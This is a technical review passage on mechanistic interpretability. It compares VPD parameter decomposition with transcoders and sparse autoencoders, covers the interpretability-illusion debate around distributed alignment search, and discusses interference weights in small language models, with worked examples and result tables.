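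Bushnaq and colleagues give a more extreme example of a decomposition that a weak test would accept. It has one component for each training text, which reproduces the model's output on that text by itself and counts as important only there. Another component, never important, makes the components sum to the original weights. If we remove all the unimportant components together, the decomposition matches the model's output on every training text, but it is only a lookup table and has nothing to do with how the model works. It fails VPD's test because the components for other texts interfere when some of them are left in.

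The stricter test also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of pieces accounts for the output on text 1 and another set for the output on text 2, a model that contains both sets should still produce the right output on both texts. The extra pieces are unimportant on the text where they aren't needed, so keeping them is one of the permitted masks. Without this property, explaining a thousand sentences one at a time would not produce an explanation that covers all of them.

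Ahmad and colleagues applied their masks directly to singular directions, so training never tried other combinations. VPD also scales the weights themselves, so it doesn't need the altered prompts that Ahmad and colleagues used. In a post about the work, Bushnaq and colleagues report that adversarial ablation also seemed important for finding the right pieces when they traced individual predictions. They think this casts some doubt on the faithfulness of some subnetworks found by other methods.

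VPD meets its own condition only in part, since a long enough search still finds ablations of "unimportant" pieces that ruin the output.

### A four-layer model in 9,972 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a language model for the purpose, with four layers, six heads per layer and 67 million parameters. About 28 million of these are in the 24 weight matrices of the attention and MLP layers, and the rest are in the token embedding, which they did not decompose. They started VPD with 38,912 subcomponents. Only 9,972 were "alive" at the end, meaning their average causal importance was above one in a million. On an average token, 205 had a causal importance above zero.

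| Layer | Subcomponents available | Alive | Used per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 1 | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| Total | 38,912 | 9,972 | 205.0 |

Each subcomponent of an attention matrix has 1,536 numbers, and each subcomponent of an MLP matrix has 3,840. The 205 subcomponents in use contain between 0.3 and 0.8 million numbers, or about 1 to 3% of the weights that VPD decomposed. All the living subcomponents together contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, which is not clearly fewer than the original 28 million. The decomposition therefore simplifies what the model does on one token much more than it compresses the model.

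VPD could use more pieces than a matrix has rows or columns, but on average it used fewer. Singular value decomposition would divide each of the 24 matrices into up to 768 directions (18,432 in total), while VPD has about 415 living subcomponents per matrix. Much of each matrix is therefore in pieces that the model hardly ever seems to need.

To measure how well the pieces reproduce the model, Bushnaq and colleagues used cross-entropy, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. They removed the remainder $\Delta$ and compared several ways of setting the masks:

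| Masks | Cross-entropy | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents kept | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Importances themselves as masks | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

With every subcomponent in place, the loss barely rises, which confirms that the pieces sum to nearly the original weights but isn't evidence that VPD has divided those weights well. The fourth row, which keeps only the important pieces, is the most relevant to the claim that 205 pieces are enough for a token. The loss there rises by 0.23, so the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct next token falls from about 6.7% to 5.3%. Random masks do less damage because they leave half of every unimportant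 piece in place on average. The supposedly unimportant pieces must therefore be useful together, even if each one contributes little.

The last column, pretraining compute recovered, shows how much of its training run the original model needed to reach the same loss. A value of 11.8% means that the model with only its important pieces predicts text about as well as the original did 11.8% of the way through training.

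The figure falls sharply with small increases in loss because models improve quickly at first and very slowly later. A rise of just 0.01 in loss corresponds to almost 18% less compute. The target model also trained on about 52 billion tokens, a large amount for its size, so its loss was probably falling very slowly for most of the run. The masked model is clearly worse than the original, but the drop from 82% to 8% looks more dramatic than the corresponding rise in loss from 2.72 to 3.02.

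Bushnaq and colleagues compare their results with those of a 16-million-feature SAE for GPT-4. Replacing one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction recovered 10% of the pretraining compute, while VPD decomposes every layer and recovers 8 to 27%, depending on the masks. They warn that the comparison assumes both models were trained with similar efficiency, which may be false. GPT-4 is also so much larger and better trained that the same percentage corresponds to a very different loss.

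The team says that including the masks from the lower half of the table in the training loss gives almost perfect reconstruction, but the importance network can then leave out pieces that aren't really removable, because nothing tests whether they are.

### VPD against transcoders

For a direct comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on the same four-layer model, some for single layers and some cross-layer. They replaced all four MLP layers at once and measured how much the cross-entropy rose. In the first comparison, it rose less with VPD than with the transcoders at any given level of sparsity, whether they counted active pieces per matrix, active pieces per MLP layer or active parameters.

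The team acknowledges that the conditions favoured VPD, because VPD had trained on the model's final predictions, while the transcoders had trained to reproduce each layer's output. VPD's training also used about 13 billion tokens of text, compared with 0.5 billion for each transcoder. The three measures of sparsity count only the pieces or features in use, not the network that selects them. A transcoder selects features with one matrix and a threshold, whereas VPD selects pieces with a transformer that has hundreds of millions of parameters.

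The team then trained transcoders on the final predictions as well. This requires a decision about what each transcoder reads. It can read the clean residual stream from the original model, or the stream as the earlier transcoders have left it, with their errors included. The table shows the rise in cross-entropy for transcoders that each cover one layer, with the best result where the training and test conditions match:

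| | Tested on clean inputs | Tested on inputs with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on clean inputs | 0.18 | 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on inputs with earlier errors | 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

VPD loses its lead over transcoders when the training objectives match. On clean inputs, transcoders with 16 active features raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for VPD. But each kind of transcoder performed very badly in the condition it was not trained for, as did cross-layer transcoders. Transcoders trained one layer at a time were more robust, raising the loss by 0.13 to 0.19 when they replaced a single layer and by 0.56 to 0.99 when they replaced all four.

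A transcoder that works only when its predecessors make the expected errors has learned to correct those errors, which the original layer does not do. These results are therefore good evidence that end-to-end training makes transcoders less mechanistically faithful. They are weaker evidence for VPD, because its training masks random selections of matrices and so includes situations much like both tests, while each transcoder was trained in only one of those situations. A transcoder trained on a mixture of clean and disturbed inputs would be a fairer comparison.

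Bushnaq and colleagues attribute VPD's stability partly to its structure. Its pieces keep the original nonlinearities and sum to the original weights, so a masked layer is a reduced version of the real layer, while a transcoder is a different function fitted to the same data. They consider the somewhat higher loss a necessary tradeoff for faithfulness. That is plausible, but a higher loss can also mean that the decomposition has missed something.

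### Do the pieces have recognisable roles?

A subcomponent can be "active" in two senses. Its causal importance indicates whether the model's output on a token depends on it. Its activation, $\lVert U_c \rVert\, V_c^\top x$, measures how strongly the input $x$ matches its reading vector. A subcomponent can have a large activation but low causal importance if later layers suppress its effect.

Bushnaq and colleagues used the first sense in an intruder-detection test. They showed a language model several passages on which a subcomponent was important and one on which it was not, and asked the model to pick the odd one out. Random guessing succeeds 20% of the time. The intruder is easier to find when the other passages have more in common.

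VPD did about as well as transcoders trained on layer outputs, and better than those trained on final predictions. This result depends on ignoring importances below 0.1, since the scores were much lower with them included. The team defends the cutoff by noting that it hardly affects the predictions (losses of 2.94 and 2.95). The more serious limitation is that a high score shows only that the model seems to need a piece in similar contexts, not what the piece computes there. The contexts also come from the importance network, so the test partly measures how consistent that network is.

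An independent test of VPD on larger models gave much worse results. *Weights Read and Write Features* applied VPD to one matrix in each of three models and repeated the intruder test. It also tested edits by choosing a feature of a separately trained SAE, removing the weight pieces that seemed to affect it most, and measuring how far the change was confined to that feature. It divided the result by the value for randomly chosen pieces, so a ratio above 1 is better than chance. ASPD is the paper's own method.

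| Model and matrix | Intruder score, VPD | Intruder score, ASPD | Edit ratio, VPD | Edit ratio, ASPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, MLP input, layer 0 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B, MLP output, layer 13 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen-3-8B, attention output, layer 17 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.9 | 6.7 |

On the two larger models, VPD's intruder scores are at or near the 0.20 expected from guessing, and ignoring low importances did not raise them. The paper's explanation is that VPD's training signal comes from the final output and has to pass back through all the later layers. That can't be the whole explanation, because the matrices in GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B have about the same number of layers above them. Adding a loss at the matrix's output raised VPD's scores only to 0.43, 0.25 and 0.24.

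The test may also understate what VPD can do. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that the importance penalty and both learning rates usually need extensive tuning for each new model. The comparison used 2 billion training tokens, about a sixth as many as Bushnaq and colleagues used, and kept an average of 32 pieces active in one matrix, compared with between 8 and 9 in their decomposition. The results show that VPD does not yet transfer easily to larger models, but they don't rule out that it could work there.

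ASPD (activation-supported parameter decomposition) does better by dropping two of VPD's requirements: that the pieces sum to the original matrix, and that the unused pieces can be removed in any combination. It learns a sparse code that rebuilds the residual stream. On each token, every active feature in the code switches on one rank-one piece, and training requires the switched-on pieces to reproduce the matrix's output.

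The paper shows that a transcoder is a special case of this looser scheme. Edits made by subtracting ASPD's pieces from the real weights do work, which good imitation alone would not guarantee. But without VPD's two requirements, training could still produce pieces that reproduce the matrix's output on familiar text while computing it differently from the matrix.

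## Whether the smaller units belong to the model or to the method

VPD and ASPD can divide the same weight matrix into different pieces, and both sets of pieces can roughly reproduce what the matrix does. A good fit therefore does not show whether the pieces were already in the model or came from the method. Some of the freedom to divide the matrix in different ways follows from the algebra of an attention head, and the rest depends on each method's training objective.

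### What stays fixed inside a head

Rotating a head's query and key coordinates together leaves its scores unchanged, but rotations are only part of the freedom. For any invertible 64 by 64 matrix $M$, we can replace

$$W_Q \to M W_Q, \qquad W_K \to (M^\top)^{-1} W_K.$$

If $W_Q$ is replaced by $M W_Q$ and $W_K$ by $(M^\top)^{-1} W_K$, for any invertible matrix $M$, the product is $W_Q^\top M^\top (M^\top)^{-1} W_K = W_Q^\top W_K$, so every attention score stays the same. $M$ could multiply the first query coordinate by 10 while the first key coordinate is divided by 10, so even the size of a single query coordinate is arbitrary. $M$ could also add the second query coordinate to the first.

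Rotary positions restrict this freedom. For two tokens at a distance $\tau$, Bushnaq and colleagues write the QK matrix of their model as $W_Q^\top R_\tau W_K$, where $R_\tau$ rotates the coordinates in pairs, each pair at its own speed. The scores stay the same only if $M$ commutes with $R_\tau$ at every distance. $M$ can still rotate or rescale a pair, but it cannot mix pairs that turn at different speeds. In a 64-dimensional head, this reduces the free parameters of $M$ from 4,096 to 64. The architecture therefore determines the plane that each pair of coordinates spans, but the choice of coordinates within that plane remains arbitrary.

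Singular value decomposition removes the freedom by starting from the product $W_{QK}$. If all the singular values differ, the singular directions are unique, except that we can flip the signs of $u_k$ and $v_k$ together. Equal singular values bring the problem back. Take a QK matrix equal to twice the identity on two dimensions:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

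The first sum uses the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the second uses the two diagonals. Both are valid singular value decompositions, as is every other rotation of the pair. If both tokens have the vector (1, 0), the score is 2. In the first decomposition, one direction contributes all of it, while in the second, each direction contributes 1. So whether the head looks sparse on this input depends on the choice of decomposition, which the matrix does not determine.

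Exact ties are rare in trained weights, but near ties cause almost the same problem. Adding 0.01 to the two off-diagonal entries gives singular values of 2.01 and 1.99, with singular vectors along the diagonals. Changing the diagonal entries to 2.01 and 1.99 instead gives the same singular values, but with singular vectors along the axes. The two matrices produce nearly identical scores, yet their singular vectors differ by 45 degrees. Franco and colleagues' toy experiment with 20 feature pairs does not cover this case, because each pair had a different target strength.

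### Feature splitting and absorption

Learned dictionaries are less constrained, because the researcher also chooses how many features they contain. In a larger SAE, feature splitting might replace a general feature for dogs with one for dogs in news stories and another for dogs in novels. Each new feature's direction can include information about its typical context, so a single active feature reconstructs the activation better than the general one did. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that, in the extreme, a transcoder could have a separate feature for every training example.

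Feature absorption is a related problem, in which a feature fails to activate on some inputs that have its property. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" along a direction $s$ and "the word snake" along a direction $n$. The activation at "snake" contains $s + n$, so a dictionary that matches the model needs two active features there. An SAE can use just one by giving its snake feature the direction $s + n$ and switching off the "starts with S" feature on that word. The reconstruction is the same, but the "starts with S" feature now has an exception that isn't in the model. This lowers the sparsity penalty whenever one property implies another.

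Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether SAEs find a unique and complete list of indivisible features. They moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones, a technique they call stitching. Some of these features improved the smaller SAE, so its list had been incomplete. They also trained a "meta-SAE" on the feature directions of another SAE. Features of the larger SAE often broke down into combinations of features from a smaller one, so they were not indivisible. Leask and colleagues conclude that SAEs may still be useful if researchers choose a size that suits the task.

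The experiments don't show that the smaller dictionary has the true features, because a meta-SAE is also a sparse dictionary with its own size and can split or absorb features in the same way. They are good evidence against treating any one SAE as the final list, but they don't provide a better list.

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, another 2025 paper, reports that the features also depend on the autoencoder's random starting point.

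Another control replaces the trained model with one that has random weights. In 2018, researchers testing image recognition networks found that some popular methods for highlighting important pixels gave similar results whether or not the network had been trained. In 2025, researchers trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, and automatic scoring rated many of the resulting features about as interpretable as those from trained transformers.

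This can happen partly because a random transformer still receives different vectors for different words. An SAE can find a direction that responds to one word or a group of words, and the examples that activate it will look coherent because the text is coherent. Readable examples alone are therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned. The control does not show that the features of trained models are meaningless, since trained and random models can get the same score for different reasons.

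### What changes when VPD runs again

VPD's strict ablation rule, which excludes a lookup table with one component per training text, also rules out milder forms of splitting. For example, a matrix might double every vector in a plane and receive inputs in eight directions spaced 22.5 degrees apart. A decomposition could split this matrix by assigning one piece, $2dd^\top$, to each direction $d$ and marking only that piece as important when the input lies along $d$.

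Each piece alone gives the correct output, $2d$. If all eight stay on, the output is $8d$, which is four times too large. Shrinking the pieces so that they sum to the original matrix doesn't help, because each piece alone would then give only a quarter of the correct output. VPD tests the pieces both alone and together, so this decomposition fails. A method that runs only the pieces it marks as important would accept the original, larger pieces.

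Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by running VPD with half, one, two and four times the usual number of available subcomponents. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and sparsity and reconstruction hardly changed. (They counted subcomponents that were active at least once per million tokens, a different criterion from the one that gave 9,972.) In transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 features, by contrast, the number of features in use grew roughly in line with dictionary size.

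This is good evidence that VPD does not split pieces merely because it has room for more. But a stable count does not mean the same pieces recur, and the count also depends on the penalties. According to the team's training advice, too weak a frequency penalty tends to produce fewer pieces, each with several functions.

To test whether features had split, the team compared the output directions of different dictionaries, counting a cosine similarity above 0.5 as a match. In the smaller single-layer transcoders, 57.0% of features had more than one match in the larger ones. For VPD, only 2.7% of the pieces in the smallest run had more than one match in the largest. But the VPD runs matched one another poorly in general, and pieces with no match also keep that percentage low. The comparison therefore supports the claim about transcoders better than the claim about VPD.

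The team also repeated each method with five random seeds. For every vector in one run, they found the most similar vector in another run and averaged these best cosines:

| What they compared | Average best cosine |
|---|---|
| Single-layer transcoders, trained on layer outputs | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on layer outputs | 0.61 |
| VPD reading vectors | 0.52 |
| VPD writing vectors | 0.48 |
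| Single-layer transcoders, trained on final predictions | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on final predictions | 0.35 |
| Whole rank-one VPD pieces | 0.28 |
| VPD reading and writing vectors before training | 0.13 |
| Whole rank-one VPD pieces before training | 0.01 |

VPD scores well above its untrained baseline, but a typical piece has no close counterpart in another run. The score of 0.28 for whole pieces comes from a stricter measure than the others, because the cosine between two rank-one matrices is the product of the cosines of their reading and writing vectors. Two pieces would score 0.28 if their reading vectors had a cosine of 0.53 and their writing vectors did too.

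Much of the difference between methods comes from the training objective. Single-layer transcoders fall from 0.81 to 0.44 when they train on final predictions instead of layer outputs, perhaps because matching every layer's output leaves less freedom than matching only the predictions. The most consistent method in the table also splits features as its dictionary grows, so agreement between seeds at one dictionary size is not enough to show that the units belong to the model. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct decomposition and suggest that a range of decompositions could be equally faithful to the mechanism.

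### A direction that works through a dormant path

Interventions might seem to settle the matter, since a direction that changes the answer must have some connection to it. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for such a direction directly. It runs two prompts and copies the part of an activation that lies along a unit vector $v$ from one run into the other:

$$\text{act}_B^{\text{patched}} = \text{act}_B + (v^\top \text{act}_A - v^\top \text{act}_B)\, v.$$

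Training adjusts the direction $v$ until the model answers prompt B as if the relevant property came from prompt A. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a direction can pass this test through a path the model does not normally use, and called this an interpretability illusion.

Their toy network takes a number $x$, computes three hidden values $h = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The output ignores $h_1$, although $h_1$ varies with the input. Changing $h_2$ would change the output, but $h_2$ is zero for every input. In normal runs only $h_3$ carries $x$ to the output, so copying $h_3$ from a run on $x'$ changes the output to $x'$.

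Patching along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ has the same effect. It changes the hidden values to

$$\left(\tfrac{x+x'}{2},\; \tfrac{x'-x}{2},\; x\right),$$

and the output is $2 \cdot \frac{x'-x}{2} + x = x'$. The disconnected value $h_1$ supplies the difference between the two inputs, and the dormant value $h_2$ turns it into a change in the output. Patching either one alone does nothing.

An MLP layer allows many such combinations. In GPT-2 small, $W_{\text{out}}$ maps 3,072 neurons to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in the IOI task by patching between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names. A 100% drop in the logit difference means that the two names' logits are equal on average.

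| What the patch replaced, at the last token | Drop in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons of the layer 8 MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in those neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of that direction that $W_{\text{out}}$ can read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
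| Direction that most changes the name movers' attention | 111.5% | 45.1% |

Patching the learned MLP direction had a large effect, even though patching the whole layer slightly helped the model give the right answer. Most of the effect disappeared without the part of the direction that $W_{\text{out}}$ ignores, as we would expect if that part supplied the signal and the rest was normally dormant. The patch also pushed the layer's output outside its normal range along the direction that shifts the name movers' attention. By contrast, Makelov and colleagues consider the directions they found in the residual stream faithful, because those directions lie between heads already known to exchange this signal and passed further tests of the mechanism.

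The result also matters for editing facts in a model's weights. Makelov and colleagues show that patching one direction is approximately equivalent to a rank-one edit of the weights. An edit could therefore work through a dormant path in a layer that never stored the fact, which would explain why edits often succeed in layers that do not seem to store it.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that don't affect the next matrix's output, so a faithful direction may contain some of that variation too. They apply the test to $h_3$, the direction that everyone agrees carries the signal in the toy network, and calculate that patching only the part of it that can affect the output keeps 20% of the effect. If the input changes from 1 to 5,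 the patched output is 1.8 instead of 5.

This calculation leaves the readable part at its shortened length, but Makelov and colleagues define the test as patching along the subspace that this part spans, which means rescaling it to length 1. The output is then 5, so $h_3$ passes. Rescaling removes the loss in this example, although Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that it would make the loss larger. The supposedly illusory direction also passes, because the output reads only one direction and both readable parts lie along it. The test therefore fails to separate the two directions in the toy network, but for a different reason than Wu and colleagues give.

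Makelov and colleagues had already acknowledged that the labels are artificial in this example. Rotating the hidden layer can make the illusory direction the one that carries the signal, while the other two become disconnected and dormant. They argue that real models differ because such a rotation would have to mix an MLP layer's neurons with the residual stream, which the architecture keeps separate. This defence is reasonable, but it relies on the architecture's boundaries to decide which description is correct.

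Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. The MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They add that a percentage drop in logit difference can be misleading. For example, if a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25%, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. This is true, but the average logit difference in this task is about 3.5, so a drop of 46.7% is about 1.6 logits. Three components with that much influence could together change the answer.

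Wu and colleagues make a stronger criticism of a second experiment. To study factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to produce one known answer, and many directions could do that without representing anything general. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on others.

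Their own IOI experiments illustrate how much the choice of measure matters. A learned direction in the combined outputs of layer 8's heads changed about 48% of answers, but a direction in any single head changed none. Merullo and colleagues had found that one direction in head 8.10 can steer a name mover, but they amplified the signal and measured attention rather than changed answers. A head can therefore carry part of a signal without being able to change the answer on its own.

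Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, later joined Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) as a co-author of the version they published at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

### When a part does more than the whole

The learned MLP direction had a larger effect than the whole layer, and Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how this can happen. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two activations, and let $w$ be the gradient, which gives the output's sensitivity to each coordinate. For small changes, patching along a unit vector $d$ changes the output by

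$$e(d) \approx (w^\top d)(d^\top \Delta).$$

The effects of patching each of a full set of perpendicular directions add up to $w^\top \Delta$, the effect of patching everything. Patching some of these directions can have a larger effect than patching all of them only if the combined effect of the rest has the opposite sign.

The toy network makes this concrete. Per unit change in the input, $\Delta = (1, 0, 1)$ and $w = (0, 2, 1)$:

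| Direction | Effect of patching |
|---|---|
| $(0, 0, 1)$ | +1 |
| $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | +1 |
| $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | −1 |
| Whole hidden layer | +1 |

The last two directions cancel in normal runs, and patching only one of them breaks the cancellation. The single direction with the largest effect scores $(w^\top\Delta + \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert)/2 = (1 + \sqrt{10})/2 \approx 2.1$, more than twice the effect of the whole layer. A method that optimizes for larger effects will move towards this direction, even though it is less faithful to this network than $(0, 0, 1)$.

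Tanyel and Ayvaz found the same pattern in language models. They trained DAS on the state just before the output in six small models, using a sentiment task and the usual cross-entropy objective. Patching the subspace it found had 2.0 to 4.8 times the effect of patching the whole state. Training DAS to match the effect of the whole state instead removed most of the excess, a result they confirmed across fourteen models. DAS also had effects inside the network at places where patching the whole state had no significant effect.

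These results suggest another way to read the IOI table. The learned direction in the residual stream had a larger effect than the whole stream (140.7% compared with 123.6%), while the direction calculated from the name movers' attention, without training on the answer, had a smaller effect than the whole stream (111.5%). The learned direction may well represent the position signal, but some of its extra effect could come from its training objective. Comparing a learned direction with the whole activation is an easy control, but it cannot prove that the direction is faithful, because a direction with a moderate effect may still work through a dormant path.

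### What could count as the model's own unit

*Stability* is the easiest requirement to check. The singular directions of a fixed matrix are repeatable unless some singular values are nearly equal, but this is also true of a random matrix. SAE features change with dictionary size and seed. For VPD, the number of pieces is more stable than the pieces themselves. In their seed experiments, Bushnaq and colleagues reran the decomposition on the same language model. Retraining the language model would test something different, since two models could solve the same task with different mechanisms.

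Tests of *causal effect* exist for all the main methods, but they vary in strength. Researchers have removed or swapped singular directions, changed transcoder features, and patched learned subspaces. A large effect is weak evidence for a DAS direction because DAS trains the direction to have one. VPD's ablation test is the most demanding, and its result depends on how long the search for harmful ablations runs. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160.

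A more specific test from the same work supports a unit that spans several heads. In layer 1, one query piece and one key piece interact most strongly when tokens are close together, and this happens in several heads. Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other query pieces had little effect on it. This is good evidence that the piece contributes to previous-token attention across several heads, but it doesn't show that this is the only valid way to divide the computation.

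*Prediction on new data* has received less attention. One of the best examples is still from Gao and colleagues, who used their bracket circuit to predict an error on long lists. Testing a direction on new examples of the same task is a weaker check, because an inflated effect can also generalise. In one experiment by Tanyel and Ayvaz, a DAS direction produced an excessive effect on all 100 pairs of test prompts.

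Bushnaq and colleagues tested a more ambitious prediction. They chose a VPD piece that was active at the start of emoticons such as ":)" and changed its writing vector to promote the letter "o". As they expected, the model became much more likely to complete emoticons as surprised faces. But a conventional update to the same matrix, trained on 947 examples, did this with fewer side effects. The team also says it chose a favourable case.

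*Short description* seems to offer a principled way to choose between decompositions, but the answer depends on what we count. SAEs describe activations with few features, while VPD describes the weights in use with few pieces. Neither directly measures the length of a description of the whole computation, which would include the nonlinear steps. When Bushnaq and colleagues group $k$ components, they use the cost

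$$\sum_i s_i\,(\log_2 k + \alpha\, r_i),$$

where $s_i$ is how often component $i$ is important, $r_i$ is how many rank-one pieces it contains, and $\alpha$ is a weight that the researcher sets. The first term is the cost of naming the component, and the second is the cost of describing its contents.

Suppose two pieces are equally common and there are about 10,000 components. With $\alpha = 1$, merging the two pieces improves the objective if each is important on more than about 13% of the tokens where the other is. With $\alpha = 10$, the threshold rises to about 60%. Two pieces with a 30% overlap would form one unit at $\alpha = 1$ and two at $\alpha = 10$, even though the model's weights are the same.

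## Interference, nonlinearity and compensation

If we agreed on how to divide a model into small parts, we could still explain it one part at a time only if the parts acted more or less separately. In trained transformers they often don't, and even unrelated parts can interfere with one another.

### Interference weights

When features share dimensions, the connections between them overlap too. Take three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and suppose that the model only has to pass each one along unchanged. Ideally, each feature would have a weight of 1 to itself and 0 to the others. The weights the model actually has are the dot products of the three directions:

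$$U = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -½ & -½ \\ -½ & 1 & -½ \\ -½ & -½ & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The −½ entries have no function and exist only because the directions overlap. If the first two features are both active at strength 1, each reads as ½.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such entries interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. They suspect that these weights are the main obstacle to describing what a connection does on all text, instead of on one prompt. Anthropic's attribution graphs largely avoid the problem by including only the features active on a given prompt. Olah et al. ask readers to treat all the claims in their informal note with low confidence.

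Interference weights are not always small, so ignoring small weights does not remove them all. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, whose meaningful and meaningless output weights overlapped in size. Olah and colleagues later reproduced this overlap in a toy model with 128 features in 16 dimensions.

Interference weights have two proposed definitions. The first is the difference between the observed weight and the weight the model would have if its features didn't have to share dimensions. The second is any weight whose removal doesn't raise the loss. Both take a lot of computation to apply, because the number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of features. Two layers with 10 million features each have 100 trillion possible connections between them.

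In the same note, Olah and colleagues question parameter decomposition's assumption that a model's weights are the sum of the weights of its separate mechanisms. Suppose a model has to double two features that are never active together, and stores one as positive values and the other as negative values of the same number. A single weight of 2 doubles both. Adding a weight of 2 for each mechanism would wrongly give 4, and subtracting one mechanism's weight would destroy the other. One could treat the shared weight as a single component, but they find this less natural when mechanisms share only some of their weights.

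Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found a harmful weight in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, trained on real text. They described its MLP layer with a transcoder and multiplied out the matrices between tokens, positions, features and logits. This gave about 331 million "virtual weights", each the strength of one direct connection.

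The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to the logits promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. Both ends of the connection are ordinary tokens, so the result can't be an artifact of a learned dictionary.

Turner and colleagues scored the weights in two ways. *Effectiveness* is an estimate of how much removing the weight would change the output distribution, measured by KL divergence. *Helpfulness* is the average rise in loss when they remove the weight, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", because other paths usually outweigh it.

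A weight's size predicted its helpfulness poorly, but nearly all of the most effective weights were helpful. Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But the 30% left after the smaller cut amount to about 99 million weights, 34 times as many as the model has parameters. In a random sample, 47.6% of the weights had positive average helpfulness. Interference is therefore only part of why the description is so long. The team thinks a better set of features would help more than a better way to filter weights.

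A large weight can also be misleading when another path cancels its effect. One transcoder feature in this model is active mainly on newlines, yet its largest positive inputs come from token positions. Position also reaches the feature through attention, with the opposite sign, and the two inputs sum to a roughly constant value. The attention heads and the newline token's own weight determine when the feature is active, but the newline weight is hard to spot because it is one of many weak weights.

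### How much robustness to demand

Many small effects can add up to a large one if an experimenter removes the right combination of parts. VPD's ablation test looks for such combinations among the pieces it has marked as unimportant. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how much damage the search could do on 128 passages:

| Search steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
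| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the damaged model is therefore much worse than this uniform model, because it gives almost no probability to tokens that are likely under the original model.

Bushnaq and colleagues would like the decomposition to be more robust, but they argue that it shouldn't have to survive every possible ablation. Suppose that 1,000 unused circuits each randomly raise or lower a logit by 0.01. Their combined effect is typically about 0.3, which the model can tolerate. If the search removes all the circuits that lower the logit, the rest raise it by about 5, which completely changes the prediction even though the model wasn't using any of these circuits in a meaningful sense.

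The team makes the search use the same masks for every passage in the batch so that it can't exploit such noise. An ablation then has to do harm on many passages, which is more likely to reveal a real flaw in the decomposition. The results in the table come from this restricted search, so noise in a single passage cannot explain them. But the search still adjusts tens of thousands of masks, which may be enough to overfit the 128 passages. Applying the same masks to new text would help show whether the harm comes from overfitting or from a real flaw.

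Bushnaq and colleagues tentatively suggest requiring robustness to the ablations that people would actually want to make. For example, someone might remove the pieces that matter only for biology and expect the model to behave normally on other subjects. This standard is reasonable for editing a model but less helpful for combining explanations of many texts into one, because the team doesn't know how much robustness that requires.

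They also suggest replacing the nearly binary importance values with a sliding cutoff. One decomposition could then give either a short, rough description of a computation or a longer, more accurate one. This would suit small interference effects, which are neither essential nor irrelevant.

### Effects that do not add up

Interference is harder to handle because the effect of removing two parts is not always the sum of their separate effects. This happens in attention even in a simple case. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens. Two parts of the model each add 2 to the first token's score, and the second token's score is 0.

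| Contributions present | Score of the first token | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 4 | 0.98 |
| Only one | 2 | 0.88 |
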